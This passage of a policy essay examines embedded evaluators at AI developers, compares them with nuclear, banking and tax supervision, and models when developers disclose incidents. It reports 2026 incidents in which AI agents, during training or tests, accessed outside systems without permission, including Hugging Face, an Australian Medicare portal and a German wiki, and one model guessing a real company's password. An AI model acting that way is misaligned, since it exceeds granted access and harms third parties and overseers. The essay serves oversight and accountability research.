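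Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits. The lack of customer data hardly limits METR when it investigates a model in internal use. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share details where they matter. The exclusion of privileged material could matter more after a serious incident, because companies often have their lawyers direct the internal investigation, and METR might then be unable to read the best account of what went wrong. Anthropic has a legal reason to withhold this material, since showing privileged documents to an outsider can destroy the privilege.

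METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is starting in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Embedded evaluators at the same company can therefore have quite different degrees of independence.

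Financial conflicts of interest are less of a problem with METR than with Accenture. Anthropic had been discussing pilots in which non-profits would use their own funds, and it says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. But six people can review only a limited amount of material. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal reviews, training records and test results. He would treat their findings as those of a pilot.

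### What OpenAI has allowed

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and two AI research labs, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said the assessments would also support its commitments under the White House accord. None of the four appears to have the access that Altman promised, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

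Transluce will work on site at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, and it may read the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides any request for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs.

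The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose Transluce had been on site during the February break-in in the fourteen-week example and had understood what happened. It could have told the company's executives and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which receives the unredacted report. But it could not have told the public, or an agency that relied on the published report, anything about the model until April.

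Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six people working inside OpenAI will look for signs that models subvert the controls on them in training, in tests and in internal use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

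OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. An employee who thinks her manager is hiding something is unlikely to start a conversation on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

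METR has more freedom in one respect, because it may set its own priorities when it examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so its role resembles a contractor's more than an inspector's.

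METR's earlier work on the Hugging Face attack shows the limits of short visits. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

OpenAI has since fired three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical point of contact for two of the investigators. Korbak, who may have a grievance, now accuses OpenAI of walking back Altman's promise. His departure also shows why an arrangement needs deputy contacts, since evaluators can keep working inside the developer and still lose the person who knew where to find things.

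These arrangements do not appear to guarantee any government agency a role. The announcements describe reports to the public, the company and, in Transluce's case, a board committee. CAISI or AISI could read what the evaluators publish, but nothing announced so far entitles them to unredacted reports or lets them direct an evaluator to investigate a particular incident.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

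The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. It has long stationed at least two at each operating site, and a third at some larger ones. Section 50.70 of its regulations entitles them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have met the usual security and radiation rules. This is close to the access that Amodei and Altman promised, except that plant operators are required to grant it. The operator must also provide an office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors can speak to workers in private, and the operator may not punish a worker for raising a safety concern with them.

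A resident inspector usually starts the day in the control room, reading the overnight logs and asking the operators about anything unusual. She may then attend the managers' planning meeting. She also looks through new entries in the corrective action programme, where staff record faults ranging from a dripping valve to a failed pump. Most are trivial, but she reads them in case the staff have misjudged one, as the engineers did with the two bug tickets. Later she might watch a safety test or walk through part of the plant. Some of her visits are at night or on weekends.

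When an inspector finds a failing, the NRC estimates how much it raised the risk of an accident and gives it a color. For many reactor findings, the NRC measures the added yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. Green means less than one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red anything higher. If a finding may be worse than green, a panel of NRC staff reviews it, and the plant can argue its case before the NRC decides. A white finding normally leads to an extra inspection. More serious or repeated findings lead to larger inspections and involve more senior officials, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down. It publishes most of its inspection reports, so people who live near a plant can follow what inspectors find and how the NRC responds.

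Inspectors can still fail to recognize a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion. Inspectors had known about the leaks but had not understood how serious they were. Recognizing such problems is harder for AI evaluators, because engineers understood the corrosion of steel far better than anyone understands a frontier model.

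### Examiners in large banks

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, though it admits that the parallel isn't perfect. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, assign permanent teams to the largest American banks. These teams plan the year's examinations in advance, but between examinations they read the bank's internal risk reports, meet its managers and update their view of its weaknesses. If a bank's trading losses suddenly grow in March, the team can ask about them that week instead of waiting for the autumn examination.

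Bank examiners have the legal power to look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A federal statute lets a bank give its supervisors privileged documents without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else. Congress could extend this protection to AI developers that share privileged documents with a public evaluator, which would remove the legal reason for one of the gaps in METR's access.

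The results are mostly secret. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The bank learns its ratings but may not publish them. Secrecy makes managers more willing to talk about problems and avoids frightening depositors, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing when supervisors have noticed a problem and done little about it.

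Even a large team of evaluators has to be in the right place. Silver-Greenberg and Protess reported in the New York Times in May 2012 that about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but none sat in the offices of the investment unit that had just lost billions of dollars on derivatives. Six evaluators at a frontier developer will have to leave many more offices without an evaluator.

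### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows that finding a problem may not be enough to get it fixed. The bank was too small to have resident supervisors, as the biggest banks do, but the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team with continuing access to it. According to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve’s Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for its peers.

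Some of these concerned the weakness that brought the bank down. In November 2021 supervisors issued six findings on how it managed liquidity, its ability to pay depositors who want their money back. In August 2022 they lowered its rating and began to prepare an enforcement agreement. They still hadn't finished it seven months later, when customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Michael Barr, who led the review, ran supervision at the Fed and favoured stricter rules, but his views don't affect the number of open findings.

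An AI evaluator could easily end up in the same position as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, with far less power. METR can publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes, which may well shame the company into acting, but it can't set a deadline for a repair or stop a training run. A standing arrangement could give each serious finding a deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which an unrepaired problem would go to the head of the government agency. The agency would need some power to act on it, or its list of open findings would grow, as Silicon Valley Bank's did.

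### When evaluators come to share the company's outlook

People who work in an office for years pick up its assumptions. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He found examiners who deferred too readily to the banks and to their own superiors. One employee told him that supervisors began to take on the interests of the banks they supervised, a problem known as capture, within three weeks of starting the job.

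That is one person's impression, but researchers have found a similar pattern in factory inspections. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' working conditions and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. The effect could be stronger in AI, where evaluators and developers often come from the same small field, share friends and may want the same jobs.

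The usual remedy is to rotate staff. An NRC inspector can normally spend no more than seven years at one site, and the OCC moves the head of its team at a large bank after about five. Senior bank examiners must also wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have just supervised. OpenAI's rules for its assessors also include cooling-off periods.

A drawback of rotation is that a new inspector may need a year to learn how a plant works. AI developers change their systems so often that a five-year posting would cover several generations of models. Rotating evaluators after 18 months or two years seems more sensible, with staggered departures so that someone always remembers the last incident. An organisation that can spare only six people for a company may struggle even to stagger them.

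The other safeguard is review by people who don't work on site. The NRC's panels review serious findings, and bank supervisors send in specialists who compare the same activity across several banks. Anthropic's arrangement with METR makes such review harder. To protect Anthropic's secrets, METR's embedded team works apart even from the METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, so colleagues who might notice the team making excuses for the company can't see the evidence. A few cleared reviewers who rarely visit the company could fill this role without spreading its secrets widely.

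### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangements. An evaluator who wants to return next year therefore has a reason to be gentle, even if she takes no money. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may "not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. The company being evaluated currently controls most of these conditions.

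The same concern arises when a state requires audits, as Illinois will from 2028, because the law can still let the company pick a lenient auditor. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), which reports on California's embrace of AI evaluators, describes them as auditing systems "on behalf of the companies that create them".

Industry funding isn't necessarily a problem when companies can't choose their regulator. The NRC and the OCC both raise most of their money through fees on the companies they supervise, but a nuclear plant can't replace an inspector it dislikes. Banks have had more choice, because they can sometimes change regulators by changing their legal form. The mortgage lender Countrywide did so in 2007, moving to an agency that had a reputation for leniency and that Congress later abolished.

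The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private evaluators against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign them to developers, so that developers would not choose their own. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. The proposal leaves testing to private evaluators partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But the clearinghouse would itself be federal, so an administration hostile to a developer could try to influence the assignments. And because joining would be voluntary, the developers with the most to hide might stay out.

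There is good evidence that neutral assignment can work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other staff repeated some of the measurements as a check. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assignment alone achieved. Repeat measurements would also be harder to use as a check in AI, where two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model meant to deceive anyone.

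Public inspectors avoid the hiring problem. They can also see classified information, so they might learn that a foreign government is trying to steal the model they are examining. A small programme needn't be very expensive. Two inspectors at each of five developers, at $300,000 a person, would cost $3 million a year. But that is 30% of CAISI's budget, and the agency would have to compete with the companies it inspects to hire them.

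Private evaluators already employ some of the people needed, and they can publish a finding that embarrasses the government as well as the company. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June essay, accepts either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Under the second option, METR's team could stay where it is, but an agency would have to approve its appointment and would receive its full report. The agency could then ask METR to look at a particular week's tickets, which neither can currently require the company to show.

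## Whether developers hold back what is costly to disclose

An agency would have less need to read a developer's tickets if the developer reported everything important in them. Economists have long studied when companies voluntarily reveal bad news about themselves. Their models help explain why some of the AI incidents of 2026 came out within days of the developer discovering them, while others stayed private for weeks.

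### When silence gives a company away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separate versions of the classic argument in 1981. Suppose five developers had zero, one, two, three and four serious incidents last year. (These figures, and those below, are invented.) Customers know this range but not each developer's number, and each incident they expect from a developer costs it $10 million in lost contracts. If nobody reports, customers expect two incidents from each developer, so each developer loses $20 million.

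The developer with no incidents can avoid that loss by publishing its record. The remaining four then average 2.5 incidents, so the developer with one does better by publishing too. The average among those still silent rises to three, so the developer with two has a reason to publish, and then so does the one with three. Only the developer with four incidents remains silent, and customers can infer that it has the worst record. Economists call this process unravelling.

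In practice, an agency could treat silence as an admission only if disclosure itself has no downside, outsiders know that the company has the information, nobody can get away with lying, and outsiders are suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which one player saw a number and could either report it truthfully or say nothing, and the other had to guess it. The guessers overestimated the unreported numbers, so players with low numbers gained by saying nothing.

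Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) adds a cost of disclosing. If publishing a record costs $12 million, the developer with no incidents and the developer with one still publish, because doing so saves them $20 million and $15 million respectively. The developer with two would save only $10 million, so it stays silent, as do the two worse ones. Customers can tell that the silent developers are worse on average, but not which of them had four incidents. The cost has to come from the act of disclosing, such as lawyers' time, a secret that rivals can copy, or a subpoena that the disclosure prompts. The embarrassment of an incident doesn't count, because customers also punish a silent company they suspect.

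Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers outsiders who can't tell whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose again that disclosure is free, but that only half of all developers have checked their logs. Some silent developers then don't know how many incidents they had, and customers expect about 2.4 incidents from a silent one. A developer that knows it had three or four can therefore stay silent and pass for one that hasn't checked.

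Dye's case seems to fit AI developers best. People know that a car maker has the results of its own crash tests, so they notice when one is missing. A frontier developer may hold records of hundreds of millions of agent runs, and outsiders don't know whether anyone has searched them. Verrecchia's disclosure costs also apply, because an incident report can lead to lawsuits and investigations. Dye's model takes a company's ignorance as given, but a company that expects bad news could also decide not to look. Signed monthly reports help because a developer that has filed one can no longer be mistaken for a company that never checked.

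### What a developer gains by concealing an incident

Whether a developer gains by concealing an incident also depends on the fine and the chance of discovery. Suppose an incident costs the developer D once people know about it, through delays, lost customers and legal fees. A developer that discloses the incident loses D for certain. If it conceals the incident and someone finds out, it loses D plus a fine, F. If the chance of discovery is p, concealment costs p × (D + F) on average, which is less than D whenever p is below D/(D + F).

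The inputs in this table are again invented, except for the two fines. One is California's maximum for a violation, and the other is the EU's 3% of turnover for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

| Cost of disclosure (D) | Concealment pays below this chance of discovery, with a $1 million fine | With a $600 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 98% | 8% |
| $5 million | 83% | 0.8% |

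With the small fine, a developer that thinks only about money conceals the incident unless discovery is almost certain. Cutting the cost of disclosure by nine-tenths, perhaps by keeping the first notice confidential, barely changes this. With the large fine, the same cut lowers the chance of discovery needed to prompt disclosure from 8% to under 1%. Confidentiality therefore helps much more when the fine is large.

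Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), show that an agency can encourage companies to come forward by reducing the penalty for those that report to roughly what they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. Deterrence stays about the same, and the agency saves the expense of investigating the companies that report. Suppose disclosure costs a developer $50 million, the fine for concealment is $600 million, and the chance of discovery is 20%. Concealment then costs $130 million on average, which is 20% of the fine and disclosure cost combined. The agency could fine a developer that reports up to $80 million without making reporting more expensive than concealment.

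If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected cost of concealment is $32.5 million, which is less than disclosure would cost even with no fine. Waiving the whole fine for developers that disclose would therefore not make disclosure the cheaper choice. The agency would have to lower the other costs of disclosure or make discovery more likely. A voluntary arrangement has no fine to reduce.

This calculation leaves out several things that favour disclosure. Customers may forgive an accident more easily than a cover-up. If the developer would lose another $200 million in business when a cover-up came out, the 98% threshold would fall to about 20%. A victim who doesn't know about a break-in can't repair the damage, so the developer's liability may grow while it waits. An agency that catches one concealment will also doubt the developer's later reports.

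Staff may also tell outsiders about an incident. If 30 employees know about it and each has an independent 2% chance of telling an outsider within a year, the chance that at least one will is about 45%. Companies can reduce that risk by informing fewer employees, but this also makes the incident harder to investigate properly.

However, the calculation treats disclosure as a single choice between telling and hiding, when a company can also wait. If an incident is awkward mainly because a product launch is three weeks away, a month's delay gives the company most of the benefit of hiding it, and the company can say afterwards that it was investigating carefully.

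### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 four developers confirmed that their AI agents had reached outside systems without permission during training or testing.

| Developer and system reached | Date of event | When the developer knew | When it told the victim or a government | Who made it public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before September | Unclear | Two outside researchers and Reuters, early September |
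| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Sydney) | 11 or 12 August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, late September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after warning signs from late May | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July, without knowing who was responsible |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one of them | Anthropic, 30 July |
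| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | Anthropic, 9 September |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July at the latest | It told the companies and authorities; dates unclear | Wall Street Journal, 18 September |
| Meta | Unclear | Late July at the latest | Unclear | Apparently Meta, by 26 August |

A long gap between the second and third columns means that the developer didn't know, while one between the third and fourth means that it knew but didn't tell.

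### Developers that did not know

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether the attack had also affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about its own investigation, and only then realised that both companies were looking at the same incident. OpenAI probably would not have asked the first question if it had been hiding something.

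This also explains why two accurate accounts of how quickly OpenAI disclosed what happened differ so much. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, counts from the attack. OpenAI counts from the day it made the connection, and says it went public "the very next day" in a statement that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

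However, people inside OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About a month before that, an internal team had noticed agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. If the reporting period had started when any employee had good reason to suspect an incident, it might have started on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. If it had started only once the company determined what had happened, it would have started on 20 July.

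Anthropic went longer without knowing about its incidents, mostly because it hadn't looked for them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, using records that had apparently been available all along. By the next day it had found all three incidents, the earliest of them from April.

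The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that the review also missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and went undetected until August. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026) explains that Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records because the company was in a hurry to publish. Staff noticed the gap while gathering records to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A tight deadline can therefore make a first report less complete, which is another reason to require a short initial notice and a fuller report later.

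A bigger fine for late reporting would have made little difference here, because the companies can't report what they haven't found. A requirement to search the logs of risky tests every month would probably have uncovered Anthropic's April incident by May.

### Developers that knew and did not tell

OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. It was unaware of the breach for roughly the first 54 of those days. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, and documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI then waited about 30 days before sending an email.

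IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the wait to "validating and investigating the facts". That may explain part of the wait, since the company was reviewing billions of agent runs. But it didn't need to finish the investigation before telling the Australians that one of its agents had entered a particular server. Under the 72-hour clause in the fourteen-week example, a first notice would have been due by mid-August.

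The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports from the tabled documents that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took almost 36 hours to notice the email and five days to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it after nine days. A named contact on each side could have saved most of that time. The documents also show that the agency's head of cybersecurity wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent. This complicates the question of who went public first, because a developer may stay quiet partly at the victim's request.

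On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of them about the Medicare breach. According to Tom's Hardware, cases that affect a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. This can protect a victim that hasn't yet repaired its systems. But it also means the public learns last about the incidents that are likely to be most damaging for OpenAI to disclose, which the company has the strongest motive to delay.

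OpenAI's German wiki incident is the clearest case of a developer failing to disclose. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, came across the OpenAI agents' activity in late August and counted more than 15,000 edits. They found it by searching the open web (Stan, 2026, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*). Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face (*OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour*, The Straits Times, 2026).

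OpenAI's explanation is that the incident resembled behaviour it had already described in its research publications, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such things. It denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. The explanation has some basis, because OpenAI had written that its agents sometimes used the internet in unintended ways. But an agency that read this general description would not have known which site to look at, or when. The timing also fits Verrecchia's model fairly well. Axios reports that in late August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over Hugging Face, and that other states had asked OpenAI to preserve documents. Another incident would have been unusually damaging to announce just then, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI kept quiet for that reason.

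The outside review of the Hugging Face attack could not have filled the gap. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates covered many of the key events but excluded the start of the wiki activity in May, the alert of 27 June and the Medicare breach, although OpenAI described the earlier warning signs in its own report. Anthropic later gave METR wider terms for reviewing Anthropic's own incidents, including access to records from outside the period in which they occurred.

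Google's case is harder to judge. In May, its AI model Gemini entered the systems of three companies during tests by Irregular, the security firm whose tests were also involved in Anthropic's incidents. Google told the three companies about the incidents, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, and notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. But it confirmed them publicly only after the Wall Street Journal reported them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended.

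If the authorities included the right evaluator, and Google notified it promptly, Google did most of what a standing arrangement would require, even without a public announcement. But Google judged for itself that its safeguards had worked. An evaluator would want to read the logs before agreeing, especially because the model had guessed a real company's password before it stopped.

### Disclosures that nobody forced

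Anthropic published its first three incidents a week after it began looking for them. The two victims it had reached hadn't noticed anything, so Anthropic might well have been able to keep the incidents secret, although Irregular also knew by then. This is evidence against the idea that developers always hide bad news when they can.

OpenAI had made that disclosure easier, though, because it had taken the first wave of criticism nine days before and Anthropic could explain at length in its post why its own incidents were less alarming. The fourth disclosure was probably harder. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a Financial Times report. A company about to sell shares has a reason to hide bad news, but securities law also makes it riskier to hide something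 investors would want to know, so the timing is weaker evidence of goodwill than it first appears.

The Medicare email, for all its faults, was also a voluntary disclosure. Services Australia seems not to have known about the breach, and it took five days to confirm the vulnerability after OpenAI described it. OpenAI (2026) also volunteered, in an update to its first statement on Hugging Face, that its models had used a small number of accounts on other services. Government evaluators have had to make similar admissions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK's AISI reported the unauthorised actions in its July tests.

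These disclosures helped other companies. OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic's review, Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July what it had found, and Irregular told all the affected developers in late July. Google and Meta presumably learned of their own incidents this way, or at least that the incidents had a common cause. A developer that considers only its own interests ignores how its report helps others, so even a fairly honest company will disclose less than the industry needs. This is a good argument for a duty to report.

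### Earlier disputes over access and documents

Complaints about missing access began soon after governments set up the evaluators. Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 that governments should be able to test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the British institute that access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. He may have been right, because the institute was six months old and nobody had settled how to share a model securely. By the end of 2024, British and American evaluators had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

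Google caused a different dispute in March 2025, when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, the document in which a developer describes its safety tests. Google said the release was experimental and published a short card about three weeks later, but critics said it lacked detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, which Google denied. OpenAI had also released GPT-4.1 without such a document in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

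Each company relied on a definition that let it publish less or later, but neither hid the existence of a model or, as far as anyone has shown, a bad result. Relying on a definition is probably the most common form of under-disclosure and the easiest to defend, because "experimental" and "frontier" have no fixed meaning. OpenAI's classification of the wiki incident as a familiar kind of misalignment worked in much the same way.

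Access has become uncertain again. The British government told ITPro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Three weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let AISI test its next models.

Developers may withhold access for reasons other than having something to hide. Minval Politika reports that some British officials suspect Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 at the request of the US administration, though nobody has confirmed this and Anthropic declined to comment. The company said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including some abroad. After the June export controls, it had good reason to be careful about foreign testers. British officials can't easily tell whether a developer refuses access because it fears a bad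 test result or because it fears its own government, so a refusal is weak evidence of either. Requiring developers to give written reasons would help officials distinguish between the two.

### Staff who speak out

Employees have revealed information that no test or published report contained. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology. Executives had told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because they reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers and was probably a private individual. The newspaper learned of the breach from people familiar with the incident, without whom the public might still not know about it.

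A month earlier, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, had signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the companies held important information about risks and had only weak obligations to share it with governments. They said ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked the companies for an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation, and for a promise that staff could go public if that channel failed.

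The letter followed a scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after Vox reported on them in May 2024. If such a threat reduces each employee's yearly chance of talking from 2% to 0.2%, the chance that at least one of 30 will talk in a given year falls from 45% to about 6%.

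Insiders probably helped again in 2026. Von Arx and Byrd could find the wiki edits from outside, but Reuters wouldn't have learned from public pages alone when OpenAI's officials found out about them. Someone also alleged that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation, but OpenAI says this is false. Outsiders can't tell who is right. This is a common problem with leaks, because a source may be mistaken, have seen only part of the story or bear a grudge.

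Claims made to an evaluator would be easier to check than leaked ones, because the evaluator could ask for the records. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. But agencies cannot rely on staff to speak out. Those who do tend to come forward late, often after leaving the company, and usually about something that shocked them. An engineer who considers an event minor will not risk her job over it, even if an evaluator would have found it alarming.

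### Incidents that nobody has heard of

This evidence can't be used to calculate how often developers conceal incidents, because the table includes only incidents that eventually became public. Suppose developers know of 20 incidents, disclose four and hide 16, and a quarter of the hidden ones come out anyway. The public then sees eight incidents, half of which the developers disclosed themselves. It would see the same if there had been only eight incidents, four disclosed and four exposed. The true disclosure rate is 20% in the first case and 50% in the second.

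The table also makes careful companies look worse. Anthropic has four incidents listed partly because it searched its old test records and then checked the ones its first review had missed. A developer with none listed may have had no incidents, may never have looked for any, or may have found some and not disclosed them. As in Dye's model, outsiders can't tell which.

Incidents that affect someone else's server are also the most likely to become public, because the victim may notice or someone else may find traces. Nobody outside the company would notice that a partly trained model had crossed a cyber threshold, or that staff had loosened a filter on an internal system. The public record of 2026 contains almost no evidence of how candidly developers report these internal events, although they make up much of what a standing arrangement is supposed to reveal.

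An agency with the right to examine could measure candour more directly. It would search the logs from randomly chosen weeks for reportable events, identify those the developer had known about, and count how many of these it had already reported. If the developer had known about ten and reported six, the best estimate of its reporting rate would be 60%. But with so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the agency would need many more examinations before it could call one developer more candid than another.

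## Whether trust-based supervision has worked in other industries

Since 2005, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run the Compliance Assurance Process (CAP), which resembles a standing arrangement. Large companies that volunteer for it report important transactions during the year, deal with a named official, and can still be examined after they file their tax returns. Two government watchdogs have studied the results, so CAP offers better evidence than anything yet available from the AI industry.

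### How the tax programme works

An ordinary audit of a large company starts long after the events it covers. In fiscal year 2012, audits of the biggest corporations ended about 48 months after the companies filed their returns, not counting appeals, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Corporate Tax Compliance* (2013). By then, the staff who understood a transaction may have left. CAP moves most of the work to the months before filing, while the people and documents are still available.

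To join the IRS's Compliance Assurance Process (CAP), a company applies each autumn and, if accepted, signs a memorandum that covers one tax year. The *CAP Memorandum of Understanding* for 2025 is "not a legally enforceable agreement", but it contains most of the terms missing from Britain's memoranda with AI developers.

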